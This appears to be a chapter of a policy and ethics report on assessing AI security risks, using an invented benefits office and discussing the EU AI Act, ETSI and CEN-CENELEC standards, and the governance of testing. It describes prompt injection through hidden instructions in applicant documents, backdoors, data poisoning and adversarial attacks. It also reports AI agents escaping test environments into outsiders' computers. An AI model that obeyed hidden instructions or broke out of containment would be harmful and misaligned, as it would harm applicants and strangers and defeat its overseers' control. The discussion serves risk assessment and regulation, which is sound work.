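HUDERIA is voluntary guidance, whereas Article 27 imposes a legal duty. HUDERIA would give the office more help in deciding whether to use AI and whom to consult, and following it would mean considering effects on public institutions as well as individuals. Hansson's method adds the question of who gains from the risk and who decides on it, which a list of affected rights can leave out. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers that is not official EU guidance, covers how to combine a rights assessment with an ethical one. Combining them makes sense because a board may object to a lawful use, such as one that saves little money and humiliates applicants.

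### Harm from protective measures

The board should assess each protective measure in the same way as the risk it reduces. Suppose the invented office buys a filter that rejects suspicious documents. It stops all six frauds a year, but it also rejects 1 per cent of the 90,000 typed applications and 5 per cent of the 10,000 handwritten or translated ones, all of them honest:

0.01 × 90,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 900 + 500 = 1,400

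The filter therefore delays about 233 honest applicants for each fraud it stops. If sorting out a wrongful rejection costs 10 euros in staff time, the office spends 14,000 euros to avoid a loss of 30,000. That saves it 16,000 euros before the price of the filter, so a report that counted only the office's money would recommend buying it.

The board can learn more by comparing different settings. Suppose a less sensitive setting stops four of the six frauds and wrongly rejects only 0.2 per cent of typed applications and 1 per cent of the others, or 280 people in total. The stricter setting stops two more frauds, together worth 10,000 euros, but delays another 1,120 applicants, which costs 11,200 euros in staff time. The stricter setting is therefore a bad choice even for the office's budget, which was not clear from the overall figures.

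The office could also have a caseworker check each flagged document within two days instead of rejecting it automatically. Most of the 1,400 people would then hardly notice the filter. A fast check would also help against the landlord who wants to delay a tenant's money. With automatic rejection, the landlord no longer needs to fool the model, because any text that sets off the filter causes the same delay.

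Medicine has a similar problem with overdiagnosis, where doctors find and treat conditions that would never have troubled the patient. In *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) apply Hansson's approach to this problem, asking how risks and advantages are distributed, whether people accept the risks and how much influence they have. Just as a patient often cannot tell that a treatment was unnecessary, an applicant may never learn that a filter caused the delay, so the office could not conclude from a low number of complaints that the filter does little harm.

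### Attacks as protest and scrutiny

So far, the attackers at the benefits office have been fraudsters, a hostile landlord and dishonest staff. Albert and colleagues argue that some people have good reasons to attack an AI system, and that the system cannot distinguish them from criminals. For example, a facial recognition system cannot separate a masked protester from a masked bank robber.

They give an example for each of three kinds of attack. Someone could use membership inference to find out whether a company trained its facial recognition system on their photograph, and so whether they have grounds to sue. A photographer could alter pictures of a demonstration so that software does not recognise the people in them. If a lender keeps its model secret, an attack that extracts information from the model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it takes race into account. A defence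 against any of these attacks also blocks the legitimate use of that attack.

Albert and colleagues also warn that an arms race could lead to more intrusive surveillance. In their scenario, protesters cover their faces, the state improves its software to recognise covered faces, and the protesters turn to specially patterned clothing and glasses. Eventually the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The scenario is speculative, as they partly concede, but each technique in it comes from published research. They recommend that vendors refuse to strengthen systems against protesters where human rights are at risk, though they admit that voluntary rules have done little to stop abuses of commercial spyware.

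In the follow-up study *Adversarial for Good*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) examined whether researchers consider such uses. They read the social impact statements in 88 papers on attacks and defences from a leading machine-learning conference. They classified 62 as treating resistance to attack as good in itself and 38 as assuming that attackers are bad and defenders good. Only eight rejected the second assumption, and the other 42 gave no clear indication. The team did the classification themselves and already held a view on the matter. Fifty-eight of the statements mostly repeated the paper's conclusions, so they may be weak evidence of what their writers value.

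Defenders of robust systems can reply that public safety often depends on robustness. The conference papers that named a specific application mainly named self-driving cars or health care. Someone who alters a stop sign as a protest endangers people who have no part in the dispute. Robbers can also use a weakness left open for protesters because, as Albert and colleagues point out, the system cannot tell them apart. At the benefits office, a researcher who used membership inference to investigate discrimination could reveal who had claimed benefits.

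Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on what the system does and whether people have other ways to challenge it. Few people would want a brake system that protesters can fool. A government that uses facial recognition against peaceful demonstrators has no good claim to help in securing it. The benefits office lies between these cases. It can reasonably block hidden instructions if it also lets a charity submit pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's name, so that nobody has to attack the model to find out whether it discriminates. If the office refuses all outside scrutiny, its security measures also protect it from criticism.

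### Adding up harm or protecting individuals

Even after identifying every group and every harm, the board may disagree about how to compare them. One approach is to calculate the expected harm to everyone, as the office does with its expected loss, and choose the option with the lowest total. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) illustrates the difficulty with a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman can stop the leak but has a 90 per cent chance of dying. Alternatively, the factory can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so this approach favours sending the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational person may still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to a single individual and infringe his rights.

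A similar choice could arise at the benefits office. Suppose one version of the model misreads 1,000 applications a year, spread evenly, so that every applicant has a 1 per cent chance of a delay. Another misreads only 800, but all of them are among the 4,000 translated applications, so those applicants have a 20 per cent chance of a delay. The second version is better by total number of delays, since 200 fewer households have to wait, but someone who wants to protect individuals from high risks would choose the first.

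There is a good case for adding up expected harms when the same kind of decision recurs many times. In Hansson's example, 400 people a year would die on the roads if seat belts were optional and 300 if they were compulsory, so choosing the option with fewer expected deaths saves about 100 lives a year. Similarly, the office makes 100,000 decisions a year, so a model with fewer expected misreadings will almost certainly delay fewer people.

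Over a large number of applications, the overall error rate becomes predictable, but the errors still fall more heavily on some applicants than others. At the office's actual error rates, someone who applies once a year for ten years with handwritten or translated documents has a 49 per cent chance of at least one misreading (1 − 0.935¹⁰), compared with 14 per cent for typed documents. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but an applicant whose doctor has bad handwriting might face the same problem every year.

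Supporters of adding up can partly answer this by giving more weight to a delay for a poor household than for one with savings. They can also ask how much extra harm the other side would accept. If the version that treats everyone equally misread 5,000 applications instead of 1,000, avoiding the concentrated risk would mean 4,200 more delays. At some point, protecting one group would cause too much harm to everyone else.

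The board could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum error rate for every group and choosing the version with the fewest errors among those that meet it. The result would depend on how documents are grouped as well as on the limit. Under a limit of 7 per cent, the office's error rate would be acceptable for handwritten and translated documents together (6.5 per cent) but too high for translated documents alone (just over 10 per cent).

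The same difficulty arises in the philosophy of risk. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) summarises Stephen Perry's example of workers exposed to a toxin, a quarter of whom will fall ill. If the illness depends on characteristics the workers already have, each worker either will or will not fall ill, and the 25 per cent figure describes only the group. A misreading may likewise depend on details of the document that the analyst has not examined. Perry concludes that a risk is not itself a harm, but he still thinks that imposing one can violate a person's rights. The board should ask how the analyst chose the groups before relying on any figure for individual risk.

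### Value judgements in the ratings

The findings that engineers give an ethics board can contain value judgments as well as facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), critics have often accused risk assessments of containing hidden values that make people too willing to accept risk. The office's ratings contain several value judgments. For example, the figure of 10 euros per misreading counts staff time but ignores the household's six weeks without money. Similarly, a tester who counts only false "pay" answers as successful attacks has chosen to ignore the landlord.

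Choosing a standard of proof also involves a value judgement. Scientists generally try harder to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist than to avoid missing one that does. In practical decisions, it can be more important to avoid missing a real effect. If engineers suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, the airline should delay the flight even though the engine may turn out to be fine. Hansson gives the example of a person who has checked a revolver and says that it is empty. If someone else then points it at that person's head and asks to pull the trigger, the person can reasonably refuse, because a mistake could now be fatal.

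If the office tests the system on 200 honest applications and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, or 1,500 misreadings a year, as with attack tests. Whether 200 applications are enough depends on how bad a misreading is. Hansson describes an "ethical gap" between the smallest risks that studies can detect and the largest that people commonly regard as acceptable. For deadly risks, he estimates that the smallest detectable risk is 100 to 10,000 times as high as the largest acceptable one. In such cases, finding no effect is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

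The board could require protection against a possible backdoor in the provider's model in proportion to the damage it could do, such as a caseworker's approval for large payments. The office could then act without first proving whether a backdoor exists. If it waited for proof of one, it would probably do nothing, because the provider controls most of the evidence. Requiring proof that there is none would prevent it from ever using a model from an outside provider.

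Hidden instructions worked in 12 of 200 tests, and that result does not depend on anyone's view of fraud. But the tester made value judgements in deciding what to count, which cases to include and how much evidence was enough. The analyst should list these choices in the report, and the board should ask whether a different choice would change the ranking.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

Once protective measures are in place, someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires organisations that operate AI systems to choose protective measures by considering cost and other factors, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". This rule is sensible when the office is risking its own money. Taxpayers have little reason to complain if the head of the office would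 rather lose 30,000 euros a year than pay 40,000 for protection. But the office's tolerance for its own losses is not a valid basis for deciding how long a household should wait for rent money.

The standard also does little to ensure that applicants learn about the remaining risk. If developers cannot resolve a threat, ETSI requires them to inform the operator, who must inform the end-users. At the benefits office, the end-users are caseworkers. Applicants seem to be "affected entities", which ETSI confusingly defines as people and technologies that are not directly affected, but this requirement does not mention affected entities. ETSI recommends supporting them during and after a security incident, but a household may already be in arrears by then.

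Asking those who bear the risk for their consent is not a workable alternative. An applicant who needs money for food and has nowhere else to apply cannot freely refuse, so ticking a box on the form would mean little. Requiring everyone's genuine consent would not work either, because a single applicant could then stop the office from using a system that pays thousands of others sooner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a requirement would also give every resident a veto over anyone who wants to drive in their town.

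Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Harsanyi thought that people would choose the arrangement with the best average result, while John Rawls thought that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Under Harsanyi's rule, people would probably choose the model version with 800 misreadings. Under Rawls's, they would choose the one with 1,000 if having translated documents counts as a position in society. Asking what people would agree to therefore raises the same dispute over adding up harm.

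A rights-based view starts from the claim that nobody may expose others to harm without a good reason. The right not to be exposed to harm cannot be absolute, since even careful driving puts others at some risk, but its limits are hard to define. Robert Nozick saw that a minimum probability of harm would be an arbitrary limit for a theory under which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Steigleder proposes a right not to be exposed to relevant harm without sufficient reasons, together with a limited right to act in ways that put others at risk, because banning all such acts would destroy people's freedom. A public office that uses an AI system has a weaker claim to that freedom than a driver does, and has to justify the risk by how the system benefits other people.

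The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, and all benefit from being allowed to drive. The head of the benefits office does not wait for benefits, so the risk is not mutual. The office could still meet the condition for most applicants if it paid them sooner on average and used advance payments to protect them from the worst delays. It could not meet the condition for the person in hiding, who gains nothing, so it would have to keep that person's address out of the system or give a much stronger reason for including it.

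The invented office could therefore divide the decision. The head could accept financial losses up to a set amount and answer to taxpayers for them. A board that includes claimants' representatives could decide on delays and disclosures, with the power to demand changes or refuse the system. It should publish its reasons and the error rate for each group, but withhold details that would help an attacker. Representatives cannot consent for every applicant, but they can object before the harm occurs, when an applicant might otherwise learn of the risk only from an eviction notice.

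## Using the findings to choose and write rules

An ethics board judges one system, but a rule also covers systems that nobody has tested. The rule-maker therefore has to decide how far a finding applies to other systems and what kind of rule it supports. This rule-maker may be the head of the benefits office, a lawyer drafting the contract with the provider, a standards committee or a parliament. The table lists suggested rules for five findings at the invented office.

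| Finding | Kind of rule it supports | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The software pays when the model gives an unrecognised answer, and a simple change prevents this | Required measure | The software must send every answer except "pay" to a caseworker |
| Hidden instructions work in 6% of tries, and no known defence stops them all | Limit on permissions or uses | The model may not release more than 2,000 euros on any claim |
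| Nobody knows whether 10 or 1,000 people a year try this | Incident reporting | Every benefits office must report the hidden instructions it finds |
| Tests cannot rule out that the model reveals a secret address, and a leak could cost a life | Prohibition | The model may not process the address of anyone in hiding |
| Only the provider can search the model for a backdoor | Duty to supply evidence | The provider must let an independent assessor examine the model |

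Rule-makers should check a known remedy's side effects before making it compulsory. The strict document filter stopped all the fraud at the invented office but delayed about 233 honest applicants for each fraud it stopped. A rule-maker who looked only at the fraud figures might have required the filter in every office.

Limiting permissions also costs money. Suppose the office sends every claim above 2,000 euros to a caseworker. If fraudsters respond by claiming exactly 2,000 euros, the expected loss from 100 attempts falls from 30,000 to 12,000 euros a year. If 1,000 honest claims exceed the limit and each check costs 10 euros, the rule costs 10,000 euros and saves 18,000. The limit also works against instructions that no tester has thought of, because nobody has to recognise them. But a gang could file more claims, and the limit doesn't protect the tenant whose landlord wants the claim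 delayed. That threat calls for a limit on waiting time, such as an advance payment after three weeks.

A reporting rule is useful because one office sees too few cases on its own. An office with six successful frauds a year and a one in ten chance of discovering each would find one about every 20 months. If 50 similar offices had to report their discoveries, a regulator would receive about 30 cases a year and could see which methods were spreading. The offices should also report how many documents they searched so that the regulator could calculate the rate of discovered fraud.

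A ban is justified if the harm is grave, the available safeguards do not reduce it enough, and no narrower rule would work. The office can protect the person in hiding by keeping one address away from the model, so it does not need to ban the model.

A recent EU prohibition makes the legality of marketing some AI systems depend on their safeguards. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, two new bans have applied under the AI Act since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that they cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Providers may not market a system intended for this purpose, or any other system that lacks adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

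Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when people try to get around them in foreseeable ways. An attack test could therefore help decide whether a product is legal, although the explanation sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The lawmakers justified the bans by citing the widespread use of "nudification" applications, so they were responding to harm that had already occurred.

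### From a British study to a European standard

The British government published a study of AI security in May 2024 and a voluntary code of practice in January 2025. The standards organisation ETSI then developed a European standard that builds on the code. Readers can therefore compare the original evidence with the resulting rules.

Manchester Metropolitan University and the consultancy Grant Thornton carried out the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's study *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). They did one literature review of government and industry reports and another of academic publications, and each team checked the other's selection. They sorted vulnerabilities by four phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment and maintenance. They also collected 23 case studies, some of real attacks and others of demonstrations.

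The researchers interviewed two experts and five Grant Thornton clients from insurance, banking and the media. Some of the clients' organisations did not know about their use of AI and its security risks, while others knew but lacked the expertise to manage the risks. The researchers acknowledged that their choice of interviewees might have biased the results and that some interviewees knew too little about how AI systems are built and maintained. They also included only English sources and found few suitable real cases, which limited their conclusions.

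The study provides reasonable evidence of certain vulnerabilities and where they arise, but weak evidence of how often attackers exploit them or what happens to people outside the organisation. None of the five clients came from a public benefits office, and the researchers did not interview people affected by automated decisions.

EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025, has 13 principles, as the voluntary code did. The standard still refers to "the voluntary Code" in its reasons for treating end-users as a separate group. It keeps the study's four phases and adds a fifth for the end of a system's life. Its first principle requires security training for staff, which fits the lack of expertise the interviewers found.

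The study most likely supported a policy already under way, and these similarities do not prove that it shaped the standard. The government published a draft of the code on the same day as the study. It had based that draft on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners issued in November 2023, which also follow the life of a system. Officials may still have seen the study's results before publication, because the literature search ended in February 2024.

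The ETSI standard leaves out the case studies and the stated limits. It lists 25 references, including the 2023 guidelines but not the British study. Eleven of the 13 principles come with a list of related publications, but the standard does not specify whether individual requirements respond to real attacks or laboratory demonstrations. A regulator would need that information to decide whether to relax or tighten a requirement. Standards committees could add a short note to each requirement describing the evidence for it, much as MITRE ATLAS grades its attack techniques.

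Some of ETSI's requirements fit the findings well. Developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so ETSI requires them to document where the data came from and how they obtained it. These records let a developer check later whether a reported attack affected its data, though they don't prevent poisoning. ETSI also requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its task, and to assess the risk of granting them. This supports the benefits office's limit on payments.

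In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The standard requires operators to prepare recovery plans for attacks on AI, but only recommends that they make sure they can restore a version known to work. The invented office would need to do both, because a plan to remove a poisoned model is of little use without an earlier model or enough caseworkers to replace it. The office probably has a developer's duties too, because it retrains its model every year and ETSI counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer.

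### Article 15 and its dates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Accuracy covers ordinary errors, and the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is. Robustness means coping with faults, errors and unexpected conditions. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. At the benefits office, a wrongful refusal could start such a loop if it entered the training cases, though it is debatable whether annual retraining counts as continued learning.

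The Act's cybersecurity requirement covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The Act lists data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and the exploitation of model flaws. It does not name indirect prompt injection, but a letter with hidden instructions is an input designed to cause a mistake.

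The article sets no maximum error rate or attack success rate. A single limit would make little sense for both a benefits office and a medical device, but the invented office can't tell from the word "appropriate" alone whether 12 successful attacks in 200 tries are acceptable. The EU relies on technical standards for more detail.

The office may have to comply with Article 15 itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended definitions, under which a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. If the office bought a general language model and built the sorting system around it, the office would probably be the provider of that system and could not assume that the company behind the model would meet Article 15 on its behalf.

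The Act was originally due to apply these requirements to systems like the office's from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The stand-alone group includes systems for access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

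Public authorities may have more time to bring older systems into line. According to the software company Modulos, a high-risk system on the market before the new date is exempt from the obligations until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented office started using its model before December 2027 and made no such change, it could have an extra two years and eight months to comply. At the current rate, the model would misread more than 5,300 applications in that time. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, would still apply.

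The European Parliament and Council said late standards were one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. They did not justify the postponement with evidence that the systems were safer than previously thought. The postponement therefore shows that the date a rule starts to apply can depend on whether institutions are ready, even if the technical findings have not changed.

### How the draft standard turns attacks into tests

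The CEN-CENELEC draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The draft's procedure starts with the system's circumstances and assets, then covers its vulnerabilities, threats and risks. The provider then chooses protective measures, tests them and documents the results. For each main type of attack, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it.

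The testing clauses largely follow the attacks listed in the Act. The table adds a test and an invented pass mark for the benefits office.

| Attack in the Act | Testing clause in the draft | Test at the office | Invented pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data or components | Poisoning resistance testing | Plant a phrase in a copy of the training cases and retrain | The phrase changes no more than 1% of answers |
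| Inputs designed to cause mistakes | Adversarial testing | Hide instructions to answer "pay" or "check by hand" | Less than 1% success for each goal |
| Attacks on confidentiality | Confidentiality testing | Try to identify people in the training cases | No better than guessing, even for unusual cases |
| Model flaws | Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Provoke answers that the software does not recognise | Every such answer goes to a caseworker |

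The draft also covers red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and may combine several methods. It has a clause on what the tester assumes the attacker knows, and without such an assumption a pass mark means little. The number of tries also matters, since showing that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeed would take about 300 independent tries without a success.

The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is good enough, but its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long. That is hardly enough space to set a separate limit for every kind of system, so providers will probably have to choose and defend many of the limits themselves. They may also use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify this in writing. This flexibility is sensible while methods are changing, but two providers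 could set very different limits for similar systems.

The standard is unfinished, according to the latest published information. The public enquiry on the draft began on 7 May 2026, and the German comment period ended on 15 July, according to the German edition of the CEN-CENELEC draft. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the standard as under development in July, although a related standard on quality management had been published. The catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

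Publication alone will not give the standard legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a finished standard and then decides whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard must be listed before providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. EN 304 223 is a finished European standard, but the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the standards for high-risk systems. An office that follows ETSI's standard may improve its security without gaining this presumption.

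### A flaw that may never go away

In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. Like Vassilev and colleagues, it compared the problem with attacks that insert commands into databases, but stressed that programmers can prevent those attacks by keeping commands and data apart, which today's language models cannot do. The Centre therefore recommended making attacks less likely and using ordinary software to limit the damage. It added that a language model may be the wrong tool for a task if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

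The argument is stronger than a list of successful attacks because it rests on how current models work, but it is still a prediction. Newer models resist published attacks much better than older ones, and a future design might separate instructions from data. The evidence therefore does not justify a permanent ban on language models in public offices. A rule could instead prohibit a model that reads strangers' documents from releasing money on its own, and require a review of the prohibition when a new design passes adaptive tests.

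At the invented office, even this narrower rule would end automatic payment in its present form, because every application contains text from strangers. The office could restore some of the speed by having the model extract only dates and amounts, which an ordinary program would compare with official registers before applying the benefit rules. A hidden instruction could still make the model report a false amount, but it could not order a payment directly. The office would have to test whether the comparison caught false amounts and whether honest applicants with incomplete records had to wait longer.

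Security engineers have long given programs only the access they need. ETSI put its text to a vote in September 2025, before the Centre's warning, so the warning cannot have caused ETSI's requirement to limit permissions. It did give engineers a further reason to apply the principle strictly to language models, because better filtering may never make it unnecessary.

### American tests of Chinese models

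In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, and the American models with 8 per cent. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did.

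Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and members of Congress proposed a similar ban for federal devices in February. Both steps came before CAISI's evaluation, so it cannot have caused them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so in this case policy led to the research. That does not make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason for outsiders to repeat them.

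Later proposals could have drawn on the evaluation. In November 2026, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two House committees had recommended barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Whether the evidence supports such a ban depends on which danger the ban is meant to prevent.

Sending confidential data to a company's servers in China is a reason to ban its app from government devices, but a much weaker reason to ban a downloaded model that runs on an agency's own computers. The agent tests point to the risk of hijacking, which remains after a download. This is a reason to keep the tested models away from tasks in which they read strangers' text and can take action. An American model that failed the same test should face the same limit, since a hijacked agent can do the same damage regardless of who built it.

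Supporters of a ban based on origin can argue that tests may miss a backdoor and that a foreign government could pressure a developer. Both concerns are reasonable for a power grid or a defence contractor, but they are about trust and precaution, and CAISI's success rates neither prove nor refute them. The comparison also cannot show whether a model's weak resistance came from its country of origin or something else, such as how much its developer spent on security training. Developers have since released newer models, so a rule that names a test will stay accurate longer than one based on a few models' results from 2025.

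### Binding or voluntary duties

A voluntary code is easier to change than a law, which is useful because adaptive attacks can quickly defeat a recommended defence. The British code became a European standard in less than a year, whereas the European Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in 2023 and the cybersecurity standard is still a draft. Small organisations can also adopt a voluntary code gradually, starting with the measures that matter most to them.

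However, a voluntary code depends on organisations knowing that they have a problem and wanting to solve it. The British interviews, though few, found organisations that were unaware of the risks. Even a well-informed organisation may do too little if other people bear the harm. The head of the benefits office has a financial reason to prevent fraud but a weaker one to prevent a landlord from delaying a tenant's money, and applicants cannot take their claims to a more careful office.

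The case for binding duties is therefore strongest where harm falls on people who have no say in the matter. Lawmakers could set a binding outcome, such as a maximum delay for entitled applicants, and leave the choice of defence to a standard that experts can revise more often than a law. Even before such a law exists, a public office can make EN 304 223 binding on its provider by including it in the contract, with a right to end the contract if the provider does not comply.

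### Standards bodies and questions of rights

A pass mark determines how much harm people have to accept, even though it can look technical. Suppose 100 landlords a year hide instructions to delay a tenant's money. If a standard allowed 6 per cent of these attempts to succeed, about six households a year would face a delay, compared with one at 1 per cent. Engineers can estimate the cost of reducing the rate from 6 to 1 per cent, but whether the office must pay it is a question about the tenants' rights.

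Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It asked for the experts' affiliations to be made public and for consultants to disclose their clients. The European Commission replied that it had no official statistics on participation and that the standards committee's online platform showed only which national standards body had appointed each expert. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

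This majority is weaker evidence of balance than it sounds, because "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the number of experts on a committee does not show who writes the text or has time to attend meetings. The Commission also argued that writing standards requires technical knowledge from industry and that companies are the main users of standards. Both points are true, but they are better reasons for including industry than for keeping secret who the experts work for.

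The dispute is partly legal because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must monitor their development and check the result, but says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. It also argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

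Outsiders can comment on a draft standard during a public enquiry, but their comments may come too late to change the first edition. To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a draft to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next edition. CEN and CENELEC describe this as exceptional and temporary. If a charity objected that a draft ignored harm to benefit claimants, the first edition could still gain legal effect before the committee answered the objection.

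Some safeguards exist. Consumer groups and trade unions take part with EU funding, and the European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after the Commission has listed it. The Commission also rejected an international standard on AI management for one part of the Act, partly because the standard's concept of risk differed from the Act's. This shows the Commission can catch a mismatch between harm to an organisation and harm to people. The division of work would be clearer if elected lawmakers, or a body answerable to them, set the limits on harm and standards committees specified how to measure it.

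### Rules that favour what is easy to measure

Rule-makers may prefer requirements that an inspector can check quickly. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems into 87 requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified. Only a minority of the requirements directly addressed sources of risk specific to AI. Most concerned procedures and documents, such as the requirement that instructions for use include the provider's contact details.

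Counting requirements does not measure their importance. Meeting Article 15's requirement to resist attacks may take months, while adding contact details takes a minute. Documents can also protect people, since an investigator needs records to find out why the office refused a claim. But the count indicates where an inspector with little time might look first, and it is easier to confirm that a file is complete than that a system is secure.

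Test results can be misleading too. Suppose a rule allowed attacks a success rate of up to 5 per cent. The invented office would fail with 12 successes in 200 tries, or 6 per cent. If the testers added another 200 tries with instructions that never worked, the rate would fall to 3 per cent and the office would pass with the same system. The rule would have to specify how testers choose their attacks as well as the permitted rate.

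Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, tests should be reproducible and suitable for verifying compliance objectively, which helps two laboratories reach the same verdict. A fixed collection of attacks easily meets this requirement, but it can make a weak defence look strong. Adaptive attacks are harder to reproduce, especially when people devise them.

A standard could make the test procedure reproducible without fixing the attacks. It could specify the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts, the available computing power and the minimum number of different attack ideas to try, and let testers adapt their inputs. Two laboratories would still get somewhat different results, so the standard would need rules for borderline cases. This variation is a smaller problem than a precise result from a test that real attackers can easily get around.

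Some harms are hard to measure. An inspector can count wrong answers more easily than measure the fear of someone whose secret address may have leaked. A rule for the benefits office could therefore combine an attack test with duties that do not depend on a score, such as keeping secret addresses out of the model.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Some AI agents have broken out of test environments and affected other people's computers. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed such cases, the European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in October 2026. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply because the agents were being used in research.

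The amended text of the Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces contains two relevant exemptions. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the exempt activities must still comply with other EU law.

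A company could argue that an accident does not turn a test planned for a closed environment into a real-world test. The Act partly supports this argument, because it defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and breaking into a stranger's computer was presumably not the intended purpose. Applying the Act after every accident might also discourage companies from running dangerous but useful tests, or from disclosing what went wrong.

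On the other hand, contained testing deserves an exemption largely because it does not affect outsiders. That reason no longer applies once an agent has entered someone else's computer, whatever the company had planned. The timing may also matter, because the second exemption covers only tests done before a model reaches the market. It would not cover this test if the company was already selling the same model.

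The wording allows both readings, and the Commission's investigations may clarify it. Lawmakers could also resolve the ambiguity by limiting the exemption to tests that remain contained and requiring companies to report any escape. Ordinary laboratory work would remain exempt, and the reports would provide information about how often containment fails.

The invented office could face a small version of the same problem. Its testers send documents with hidden instructions through a copy of the system with payments disconnected. If a configuration error sent ten of these documents to the live system, they would displace honest applications in the queue. The office could hardly rely on the exemption for testing before use, because its system is already in service. The delayed households would need their money just as urgently as if an attacker had caused the delay.

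## Who should test, who must be told and when to test again

The provider of the benefits office's model earns a licence fee, and the head of the office saves on staff costs, so both have a reason to hope for good test results. They also have the best access to the system. Testers who are more independent usually have less access, so the office has to weigh one against the other.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Incentives |
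|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Model, training data, older versions | Knows the model but not the office's cases | Bad results cost sales |
| Deployer | The whole system in use, its records and staff | Knows the cases but often little about attacks | Bad results may end the savings |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Usually experienced in attacks | Wants the next contract |
| Public institute | Often more than other outsiders get | Can be high, but covers few systems | Nothing to sell, but a government sets its priorities |
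| Independent researcher | Usually only what any user can see | Varies widely | No client to please, but striking failures are easier to publish |

Outsiders have sometimes found much worse results than developers reported, as with Epic's sepsis model and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. These cases don't show how often developers' tests mislead, because a study that confirms a company's figures attracts less attention.

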